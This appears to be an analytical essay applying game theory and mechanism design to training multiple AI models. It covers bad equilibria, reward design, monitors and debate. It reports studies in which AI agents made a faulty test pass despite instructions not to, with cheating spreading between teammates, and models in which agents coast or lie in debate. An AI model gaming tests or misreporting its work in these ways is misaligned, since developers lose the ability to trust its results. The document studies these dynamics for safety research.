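The best outcome is for one player to ask and the other to oversee, and this is an equilibrium. Acting and trusting is also an equilibrium, because neither player can prevent the harm alone and either would lose 3 points by trying. The matching game is also a potential game with shared rewards, and it has the same problem.

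A larger penalty for harm doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. Overman and Bayati prove that if the penalty is large enough and every unsafe strategy has at least some minimum chance of causing harm, every pair of strategies with the highest possible shared payoff is safe. They also prove that a safe equilibrium exists, although they test it only against changes of strategy that keep the system safe. Neither result rules out an equilibrium in which the players could do better only by changing together. The developer could remove this equilibrium by letting the human intervene without being asked, but Overman and Bayati exclude that option to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible.

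The penalty does affect how easily players can escape. In the table, the agent gains by asking if the human oversees more than 10 percent of the time, and the human gains by overseeing if the agent asks more than 10 percent of the time. This threshold is the cost of 3 divided by the expected loss of 30. An expected loss of 300 would lower the threshold to 1 percent.

Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on tasks like this one. They report ten successful runs. In risky situations, the agent learned to ask 99.4 percent of the time and the simulated human learned to oversee 99.8 percent of the time. In safe situations, the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 percent. The players therefore learned when to intervene as well as how to coordinate.

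One experiment tested unequal penalties in a small grid world where an agent had to avoid lava. The human's penalty for overseeing was ten times the agent's penalty for asking, but the two still learned to avoid all the lava. The theory gives little assurance in this case, because with the experiment's settings its approximate guarantee allows the human's payoff to fall by up to 200 points, while the penalty for touching lava is 50.

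The language models had a favorable start because their instructions told them to ask or oversee when an action seemed risky, and both did so about 85 percent of the time before training, far above the threshold in the door example. A human supervisor who was used to a reliable agent might check much less often. If the supervisor checked less than 10 percent of the time, the agent would earn more by not asking, and once it rarely asked, the supervisor would have no reason to check.

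## Rewards that leave only one equilibrium

The bad equilibrium in the door example exists because neither player can prevent the harm alone. Teams of workers face a similar problem when a project needs everyone's effort. In *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter (2003) found the lowest rewards that make everyone work in every equilibrium.

### Teams that share one result

Suppose two models each write half of a program, and the developer can test only whether the whole program runs. A model that reasons carefully always gets its half right, but loses 1 point to a penalty on long reasoning. A model that shirks by skipping this reasoning gets its half right 50 percent of the time. The program runs with probability 1 if both models reason carefully, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.25 if neither does. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) uses a two-worker version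 of Winter's model with this structure.

If the other model works, working raises the chance of success by 0.5, so a bonus for success must exceed 2 to cover the cost. With a bonus of 2.1 each, one model's payoffs are:

| | Other works | Other shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| Shirks | 1.05 | 0.53 |

Both models working and both models shirking are each an equilibrium. With this bonus, a model gets more reward from working than from shirking only if the other model works more than about 90 percent of the time.

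If the other model shirks, working raises the chance of success by only 0.25, so the bonus must exceed 4 to make working worthwhile. The developer can remove the bad equilibrium by giving one model a bonus of 4.1. That model works whatever the other does, and a bonus of 2.1 is then enough to make the other work. The bonuses total just over 6, compared with just over 4 when the bad equilibrium remains.

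Giving both models a reward of 4.1 would also leave only one equilibrium, at a total of 8.2, so uniqueness doesn't require unequal rewards. Winter showed that the publicly known rewards with the lowest total can be unequal even when the workers are identical. These rewards must all differ if each extra worker raises the chance of success by more than the last one did.

The range of rewards can be a problem even if the developer doesn't mind how much reward it gives in total. In a lecture also called *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter (2024) gives an example in which three almost identical workers get bonuses of about 8, 4 and 2. By the same formula, ten models would need bonuses ranging from 2 to 1,024. If the developer can't offer such large bonuses, it can reduce the penalty on reasoning instead, because only the ratio of bonus to penalty matters.

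The developer must also know the models' cost of effort. If the true cost is 10 percent higher than assumed, 1.1 instead of 1, the bonuses must exceed 4.4 and 2.2. Bonuses of 4.1 and 2.1 would then make shirking by both models the only equilibrium, because the second model shirks whatever the first does, and the first then shirks too.

Halac and colleagues show that secrecy lowers the total to about 5.33 and makes the rewards equal. In one version of their scheme, the developer draws a number from 1 to 100, gives it to one model at random, and gives the other the next higher number. The developer shows each model only its own number. A model with number 1 gets a bonus just over 4 and always works. For a model with number 2, there is an even chance that the other has number 1, so a bonus just over 8/3 is enough. The same reasoning applies up to number 100. If a model has number 101, the other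 must have number 100, so a bonus just over 2 is enough.

The scheme relies on a long chain of reasoning, as Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism does. In training, a model's reward for working on a high number would depend on what the models had already learned to do on lower numbers. The scheme also needs the rare bonus above 4 to start the chain, so it doesn't help if rewards can't exceed 4.

Winter points out in a lecture that rewards can be lower still if workers move in sequence. Suppose the second model sees whether the first worked. With a bonus of 2.1, it does best by working if the first model did and shirking otherwise. The first model then raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 1 by working, so a bonus slightly above 4/3 is enough for it. But this assumes the models play a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the second model has learned to shirk in every case, the first has no reason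 to work, and both shirking is still an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

### Promises that nobody has to pay

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outsider who can promise players extra payments that depend on what everyone does, but can't fine anyone or change the game's rules. In their example, two users choose between a fast and a slow service, and either service runs at half speed if both choose it. The outsider wants user 1 to choose the fast service and user 2 the slow one, so it promises user 1 an extra 10 if both choose fast, and user 2 an extra 10 if both choose slow. The table lists user 1's payoff first.

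| | User 2 chooses fast | User 2 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 chooses fast | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| User 1 chooses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

The promises make the fast service better for user 1 and the slow service better for user 2, whatever the other user does. This rules out the reverse arrangement, which the users could otherwise settle on. They never choose the same service, so the outsider pays nothing.

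In general, the lowest cost of making players choose a target outcome is

the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by departing from the target alone.

This sum is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium, so the outsider can use promises to make any Nash equilibrium the only reasonable outcome without paying anything, provided it can see what the players do and they trust it to pay. In the programming team, the developer could keep both bonuses at 2.1 and promise an extra point to any model that works while the other shirks. But the developer sees only whether the program runs, so it can't make a promise that depends on who worked.

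With the two reporters, the developer does see the actions. Suppose the true state is A, and the developer promises 2 points to a model that says "A" when the other says "B". Saying "A" now earns 1 point more than saying "B", whatever the other model does. Training would push both models toward "A" even if both started out falsely saying "B", as long as they sometimes tried "A". Once both had learned to say "A", the developer would no longer give out the 2 points.

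The promise works only if the developer names the true report in it. A developer who made this promise for every answer would get "A" for every answer, right or wrong. Let x be the extra reward for saying "A" when the other model says "B", and y the extra reward for saying "B" as well. In state A, the developer needs x > 1 + y, so that a model switches to "A" when both are falsely saying "B". In state B, where "B" is true, the developer needs 1 + y > x, so that neither model switches away from it. No x and y satisfy both conditions. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that promises fail for the same reason in an example where players receive private signals that the outsider can't see.

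The developer can avoid this contradiction by investigating every disagreement and giving the 2 points to whichever model proves to be right. A model then earns 1 point for telling the truth and 0 for lying if the other model is truthful, and 2 for telling the truth and 1 for lying if the other model lies. If the models never make mistakes, they never disagree in equilibrium, so the developer never has to investigate. But if each is independently wrong about 10 percent of answers, they disagree on 18 percent. The developer must also be able to tell which model is right, and it can't do that for the hardest questions without help.

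A similar promise would remove the bad equilibrium in the door example. If the agent gets 4 extra points for asking when the human trusts, it does better by asking whether the human trusts or oversees, and the human then does better by overseeing. But in a safe situation the human would have no reason to oversee, so the agent could lose 3 points by asking and gain the 4 extra points. It would learn to ask about everything unless the developer limited the promise to risky situations.

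Promises are also harder to design when the developer would accept several outcomes. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, prove that finding the cheapest promises is then NP-hard, even with two players and a budget of zero. The hard part is choosing, for each unwanted strategy, which acceptable strategy should beat it.

### What changing the rewards can achieve

A developer usually controls the whole reward, not just additions to it. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Game Changer Problem* how many different reward values a designer needs to make a chosen set of actions the only equilibrium. In a general-sum game, two are enough, because the designer can give each player the higher value for its target action and the lower value for anything else. This requires the designer to recognize the target action, which a developer often can't do when the goal is a true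 answer.

A two-player zero-sum game needs at least three payoff values to have a single equilibrium in fixed strategies. At that equilibrium, the first player must get less by switching strategies and more if the second player switches. A debate that always ends in a clear win or loss has only two payoff values, so it can't have a single equilibrium of this kind. In the prime-counting game, for instance, all of Bob's strategies are equilibrium strategies.

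With three reward values, a designer can get a strong guarantee about where learning leads. Han and colleagues show that if a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, and neither player randomizes in it, then it is also the game's only correlated equilibrium. Learning rules that lead players toward a correlated equilibrium can therefore lead them only to this one.

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* that a target in which players randomize can be the unique equilibrium of a zero-sum game only if both players randomize among the same number of actions. So a developer can't choose zero-sum rewards that leave only an equilibrium where the defender has one fixed policy and the attacker randomizes among five attacks. If the attacker is willing to use all five, it can also use them in other proportions without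 giving the defender a reason to change.

One common way of adding rewards can't remove any equilibrium. Developers often reward intermediate progress by giving each situation s a score Φ(s) and adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever play moves from s to s′, where γ is the weight on future rewards. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that every Nash equilibrium survives this change. Over a whole task, the additions cancel out except for the score of the starting situation, which no player can affect. Such rewards may help models learn faster, but the bad equilibria remain.

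### Linking the rewards of two biased models

Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which the designer doesn't know the right action but still obtains a single equilibrium close to it. Two models each output a number, such as the cost of a project. Both have access to the right number, θ, but model i has a bias bᵢ. Its own payoff from outputting aᵢ is −(aᵢ − θ − bᵢ)², which is highest at θ + bᵢ. The designer's loss is the sum of the two squared errors (aᵢ − θ)².

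The designer knows neither θ nor the biases, but knows a curve b₂ = f(b₁) on which they lie. The function f is continuous and strictly decreasing, with f(0) = 0, so the biases have opposite signs unless both are zero. The gap b₂ − b₁ is then enough to identify both biases. Let g(s) be model 1's bias when the gap is s, so model 2's bias is g(s) + s. The designer observes the difference D = a₂ − a₁ and pays

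r₁ = 2η ∫₀^(D/η) g(s) ds + D²/2

r₂ = −2η ∫₀^(D/η) (g(s) + s) ds + D²/2,

where η is a small positive number of the designer's choice.

Each model's total payoff, including its own preference, is strictly concave in its own number, so it has exactly one best reply to any number the other names. When both models play best replies, subtracting one condition from the other leaves D = η(b₂ − b₁). Only one difference is therefore possible, and it determines both numbers:

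a₁ = θ − η(b₂ − b₁)/2 and a₂ = θ + η(b₂ − b₁)/2.

The designer's loss is η²(b₂ − b₁)²/2. The difference between the numbers reveals the biases, and the rewards use it to cancel them.

Suppose the designer knows that the biases are exactly opposite, and they happen to be 1 and −1. Without rewards, the models name θ + 1 and θ − 1, and the loss is 2. With η = 0.1, both rewards simplify to −4.5D². The best replies are

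a₁ = θ + 1 + 4.5D and a₂ = θ − 1 − 4.5D,

so D = −2 − 9D, which gives D = −0.2. The models name θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.02.

In this case the rewards are an equal penalty for disagreeing, which works because the two biases cancel out. It fails if model 2's bias is always twice as large as model 1's and in the opposite direction, for example 1 and −2. Under any equal penalty, the two errors still add up to −1, as the biases do. Even a very large penalty only brings both models to almost exactly θ − 0.5, so the loss never falls below 0.5. The linked rewards for this curve, again with η = 0.1, are about −2.8D² for model 1 and −6.2D² for model 2. The heavier penalty moves the more biased model further, and the loss is 0.045.

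If the biases don't lie on the assumed curve, the equilibrium is still unique but can be badly wrong. Suppose the designer expects opposite biases, but both are actually 1. The models name the same number, θ + 1, so D is 0 and the rewards have no effect. The loss is 2, the same as without them. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, could easily share a bias. Bergemann and colleagues describe how to link rewards when the biases don't lie on a known curve as an open problem.

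The models' own preferences also have to depend on θ. If the models wanted only reward, they would play the same game for every θ, and with the penalty −4.5D² they could settle on any shared number. The designer therefore relies on models that already prefer something close to the right answer.

### A weak monitor that chooses the rewards

Bergemann and colleagues also study a monitor that can't do the task itself but can detect the bias of a stronger model, the actor, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The right action θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor observes the actor's bias b but not θ. It also has its own bias w, so its payoff is highest when the actor chooses θ + w. The human can let the monitor approve or reject the actor's involvement, limit which actions the actor may take, or set the actor's rewards. After a rejection, the action is fixed at 0.5.

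Their formulas give these losses for the human when the monitor's bias is 0.1:

| Monitor's power | Actor's bias is 0.3 | Actor has no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limit the actions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set the rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets the rewards can make the actor do exactly what the monitor wants, so the human's loss depends only on the monitor's bias. This helps the human a lot if the actor is badly biased, but does harm if the actor is unbiased.

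The human can do better by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias b̂ that the actor might have. For actions a between 0 and 1, the schedule for b̂ gives a reward of −2b̂a, which makes an actor with bias b behave as if its bias were b − b̂. If the monitor picks the schedule for the true bias, the actor chooses θ.

A biased monitor would rather pick a schedule that leaves some bias in place. To prevent this, each schedule also permits two extreme actions, ā and 1 − ā, and forbids everything else. The rewards for the extremes are set so that the actor takes ā when θ + b − b̂ is above 1, and 1 − ā when it is below 0. Neither happens if the monitor is truthful, apart from ties at θ = 0 and θ = 1. If the human knows that the monitor's bias is at most w̄ in either direction, it is enough to choose

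ā > 1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄).

For a limit of 0.1, ā can be 1.6. Suppose a monitor with a bias of 0.1 reports the actor's bias as 0.2 when it is 0.3. In 90 percent of cases, the actor chooses θ + 0.1, the monitor's ideal action. In the other 10 percent, it chooses 1.6, which is far above the monitor's ideal action for any θ. The monitor's expected loss is 0.030, compared with 0.010 for a truthful report. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the truthful schedule is the monitor's only best choice for every bias within the limit. The actor then almost always has a single best action, θ, so the human's expected loss is zero.

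The guarantee fails if the monitor's bias exceeds the limit. With ā still at 1.6, a monitor with a bias of 0.5 can reduce its own loss from 0.25 to 0.049 by understating the actor's bias by 0.3. The human's loss then rises from 0 to 0.234, which is higher than the loss of 0.083 from always choosing 0.5 without consulting either model.

The human could assume a larger limit, but that increases the loss from honest mistakes. If the monitor tries to be truthful but reads the actor's bias as 0.05 too low, the actor takes the upper extreme action 5 percent of the time. With ā = 1.6, the human's loss is about 0.022. A limit of 0.5 requires ā to be at least about 2.62, and with ā = 2.7, the same mistake leads to a loss of 0.151. The result assumes that the monitor reads the bias perfectly, and Bergemann and colleagues leave robust full implementation to future work.

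## Which equilibrium training reaches

When a developer can't remove every bad equilibrium, the outcome depends on where the models start and how they learn. They may be unlikely to reach the good equilibrium even if it gives all of them higher reward.

Suppose two models share a task, and each can either do careful, honest work or coast. The table lists one model's payoff.

| | Other is careful | Other coasts |
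|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Coasts | 3 | 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both models to work carefully, and also for both to coast. If one model works carefully with probability q, the other earns 4q on average by working carefully and 3 by coasting. A model therefore moves toward careful work only if the other works carefully more than 75 percent of the time.

Let x and y be the two models' probabilities of being careful. The first model's payoff changes with x at the rate 4y − 3, and the second's changes with y at the rate 4x − 3. If training moves each probability at these rates, the sum x + y changes at the rate 4(x + y − 1.5). Both models become careful if the sum starts above 1.5, and both end up coasting if it starts below. Only 12.5 percent of possible starting pairs lead to the better equilibrium, where both are careful. Game theorists call the set of starting points that lead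 to an equilibrium its basin of attraction.

Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, introduced risk dominance as a way to compare such equilibria. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action earns more on average against a partner who picks each action half the time. Here careful work would earn 2 against that partner and coasting 3, so coasting is risk-dominant, even though both players earn less when both coast than when both work carefully. Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless expected fully rational players to choose the equilibrium that pays everyone more, but a training program that follows the current reward doesn't compare the payoffs of the two equilibria.

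The developer can enlarge the good catchment without removing the bad equilibrium, by paying a bonus for careful work done alone.

| Bonus | Partner must be careful more than | Starting pairs that lead to careful work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 33% | 78% |

A bonus above 3 would remove the bad equilibrium altogether. To pay any of these bonuses, though, the developer has to recognize careful work.

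The equilibrium that training reaches from a given starting point also depends on the learning rule. A model that almost always does the same thing rarely tries the alternative, so it may change more slowly. Suppose training multiplies the first model's rate of change by x(1 − x) and the second's by y(1 − y). If the models start out careful 95 and 50 percent of the time, respectively, the first now becomes less careful slowly enough for the second to become more careful, and both end up careful. Under the original rule, both end up coasting.

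### Rare mistakes in a large population

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a population of players who usually choose the best reply to what the others are doing but occasionally act at random. Suppose 100 models play the game above with one another. If all are careful, about 25 must coast by accident at the same time before coasting becomes the better reply for the rest, whereas if all coast, about 75 must be careful by accident before being careful does. As mistakes become rarer, 75 simultaneous mistakes become unlikely much faster than 25 do, so in the long run the population spends almost all its time coasting, wherever it started.

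In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) reached the same result for two-action games. In his model, each player looks at a sample of past play and usually chooses the best reply to it.

However, the long run can be extremely long. If each of the 100 careful models coasts by mistake 1 percent of the time, the chance that more than 25 do so in the same round is below one in a trillion trillion. A training run would end long before that happened, so for a large population, the starting point matters more than risk dominance in determining which equilibrium training reaches. Two models with noisy updates can cross from one catchment to the other much sooner.

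### Averages that settle while play keeps moving

The most general guarantees about learning concern regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking the best single action. Many learning rules make average regret shrink to zero whatever the other players do. If every player uses such a rule, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In these equilibria, a shared signal may link the players' choices, and no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action.

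This guarantee does little to determine which equilibrium the players reach. If the two models are both careful in some rounds and both coast in the others, neither has any regret, whatever the proportion of careful rounds. A coarse correlated equilibrium can even include strictly dominated actions, so the theorem alone doesn't ensure that players will discard them. Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism depends on players doing so, and therefore needs a learning rule that also drops dominated actions.

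Two-player zero-sum games have a stronger guarantee. If both players' average regret goes to zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. But a developer normally uses the last version of a model, and the model's strategy may keep changing during training even as the average approaches an equilibrium.

For example, let the players choose numbers x and y, with payoffs xy and −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take small steps of size η in the direction that raises their own payoff, then

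x becomes x + ηy, and y becomes y − ηx.

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the players are 64 percent farther away after 100 steps. If they take turns instead, with the second player responding to the first player's new number, they circle the equilibrium without approaching it or spiraling away.

A penalty on large numbers can stop the cycling. If each player also loses τ/2 times the square of its own number, the distance shrinks whenever 2τ is greater than η(1 + τ²). A penalty of τ = 0.1 is enough for the step size above.

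### Forgetting how to catch a lie

Irving and colleagues feared a similar cycle in debate. Agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to an agent that happens to lie. A small game shows how this could happen even if both debaters are honest in every equilibrium. An honest debater can be on guard, meaning it still knows how to expose lies, or off guard. The table gives one debater's payoff, and the other debater gets the negative of that amount.

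| | Other is honest, on guard | Other is honest, off guard | Other lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, on guard | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Honest, off guard | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Lies | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

In every equilibrium, both debaters are always honest and are on guard at least half the time. But once nobody lies, being on guard brings no extra reward, so training does nothing to preserve the skill. If a debater drifts until it is off guard more than half the time, its opponent gains by lying. Being on guard then brings more reward again, and the cycle can repeat.

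If staying on guard puts a debater at any disadvantage, the equilibrium itself includes some lying. Suppose an off-guard debater beats an on-guard one by 0.02, perhaps because it can spend more of its turns on its own case. In the only equilibrium, each debater then lies in about 5 percent of debates, just often enough to make guarding against lies worthwhile.

### Mechanisms for players who adjust step by step

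Some economists have asked which mechanisms work if players keep moving to better replies. The energy authority's game is one such mechanism. In each state, either Alice or Bob has a choice that is better whatever the other does, and the other has one best reply to it. If they change their choices one at a time, and only when the change helps the player making it, they reach the intended fuel from any starting point in at most three changes.

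Cabrales (1999), in *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information*, studied this kind of adjustment in general mechanisms, including versions of Maskin's. The favorable results hold only if players have some chance of trying every improving message. A language model that has stopped producing a certain kind of answer doesn't meet this condition.

Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in Adaptive Better-Response Dynamics*, identified the goals that such players can reach and then stay at. The goal must satisfy quasimonotonicity, a variant of Maskin monotonicity that compares only the outcomes a player likes strictly less than the wanted one. The goal must also never select an outcome that is the worst possible for any player. These are the same conditions under which a mechanism can implement the goal in strict equilibria, where any player who switches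 alone does worse. Strictness prevents the kind of drift that undermines the honest debaters, who lose nothing by letting their guard down.

In *Supermodular Mechanism Design*, Mathevet (2010) designs payments that bring a game's lowest and highest equilibria as close together as possible, and gives conditions under which only one equilibrium remains. The games are supermodular, meaning that each player gains more by raising its own action when the others raise theirs. In such games, players who adapt in any of a broad range of ways end up between the lowest and highest equilibria. The careful-work game is already supermodular, but its lowest equilibrium is coasting and its highest is careful work, so supermodularity alone doesn't rule out coasting. The method requires players to value the payments in the same way as money, and limits on how strongly one player's action can discourage another's.

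Patient learning doesn't avoid the earlier obstacle for models whose preferences depend only on reward. Their rankings are the same in every state, so only a constant goal can satisfy quasimonotonicity.

### Which behaviors training selects

Biologists use the Price equation to describe how selection changes the average of a trait, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies it to reinforcement learning. Let z be a trait of an answer, such as whether it shows careful work, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. The average of w is 1, so

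change in the average of z = Cov(w, z).

A trait becomes more common if the answers that training makes more likely tend to have it. For a small update that raises each answer's probability in proportion to its reward, the change in the trait's frequency is proportional to the covariance between reward and the trait. In experiments with language models, estimates from this relationship closely tracked how often the traits appeared.

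In the careful-work game, the covariance is x(1 − x)(4y − 3), which is the slower learning rule described above. The factor x(1 − x) is about 0.01 if a model is careful 1 percent of the time and 0.25 if it is careful half the time, so the reward has almost no effect on a behavior that the model rarely tries. The factor 4y − 3 depends on the partner, so training can make the same behavior more common with one partner and less common with another.

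Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test claims they had mostly argued about in words. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

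A developer could use such measurements to see which way a model is moving at a particular checkpoint. In a game with several learners, however, the pressure on each model changes as the others change. A model that is becoming more careful may start becoming less careful if its partner puts in less effort, so the developer would have to track all the models together.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

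*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how AI agents respond to cheating by their teammates. In 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 sessions, agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

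Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 percent of the time. In the first team experiment, agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions, and the instructions said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Even while the record was still empty, 33 percent of agents cheated. In later rounds, 94 percent cheated if the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent if it contained only honest work.

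These last two figures look like two stable conventions, one honest and one dishonest. But the teams had formed their own records, so those with honest records may simply have had problems on which agents were less likely to cheat. In another experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
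| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A team of these models that started out honest would be unlikely to stay that way. Even at gpt-4.1's cheating rate of 9 percent, a team of 16 agents acting independently would get through one round without any cheating only about 22 percent of the time. Once one agent cheated and the system accepted it, most of the team would follow.

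The agents' situation also differed from the game with careful work, because an agent's code passed or failed the tests whatever its teammates did, so their cheating didn't make honest work less rewarding. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have cheated when alone too, and one that cared only about the rule would never have cheated. The models' parameters were fixed throughout, so training couldn't have moved them to another equilibrium. Imitation, or drawing conclusions from what teammates had done, explains the results better.

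Vaid considers two explanations, and both have some support. Agents may infer from an accepted cheat that the team permits cheating, or they may learn from it how to cheat. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96 to 68 percent, although the code in the record was the same. Yet when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of agents who saw one still cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail also increased cheating, from zero among agents that saw an empty record to 14 percent among those that saw six honest failures.

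The habit of cheating mostly disappeared when the conversation was not carried over. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over four rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating had not become a convention that carried over from task to task.

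Training could make such a change permanent. If a developer rewarded agents for accepted submissions, cheating would correlate positively with reward, so each update would make it more common. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats would produce lasting misbehavior.

### What a developer can adjust

Changing the starting policy is the most direct way to influence which equilibrium training reaches. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that whether training selects a pattern of reasoning depends on how likely the pattern is at the start as well as how much reward it earns. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics and calls for attention to a model's alignment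 just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. A good starting policy has limited value if the developer can't observe the behavior that matters. Two models that are careful 80 percent of the time on easy questions and 60 percent of the time on hard ones could learn to be careful only on the easy ones.

A penalty for drifting from the starting policy can remove one of the equilibria. If the penalty in the careful-work game is τ times the KL measure of drift, the equilibria are:

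| Careful at the start | Penalty τ | Careful at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 1 | 6% |
| 90% | 0.1 | almost 0%, about 72% or almost 100% |

With the larger penalty, only one equilibrium remains, but the starting policy determines whether it is good. A model that starts careful half the time ends up almost always coasting. With the smaller penalty, the bad equilibrium returns. The middle equilibrium is unstable, so training would tend to move away from it.

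Training against past opponents helps keep a model from forgetting its defenses. If 10 percent of a debater's opponents are stored models that lie, staying on guard earns 0.04 more per debate than going off guard, even when all current debaters are honest. Kirchner and colleagues similarly trained each verifier on the provers from all earlier rounds. This method protects only against tactics that resemble those of the past opponents.

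The same method can do harm when models have to cooperate. If 30 percent of a model's partners in the careful-work game are old versions that always coast, careful work earns at most 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 while coasting earns 3, so the good equilibrium no longer exists. A developer training models to cooperate should instead pair them with fixed partners that behave well. These partners would have to make up more than 75 percent of the pairings to rule out coasting.

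Update order can also decide the result. Suppose the developer fully trains one of the two models that start out careful 95 and 50 percent of the time before updating the other. If the 95 percent model goes first, it learns to coast because its partner is careful too rarely, and the partner then learns to coast as well. If the 50 percent model goes first, both learn to be careful. The developer should therefore update the less careful model first, but needs a way to identify it.
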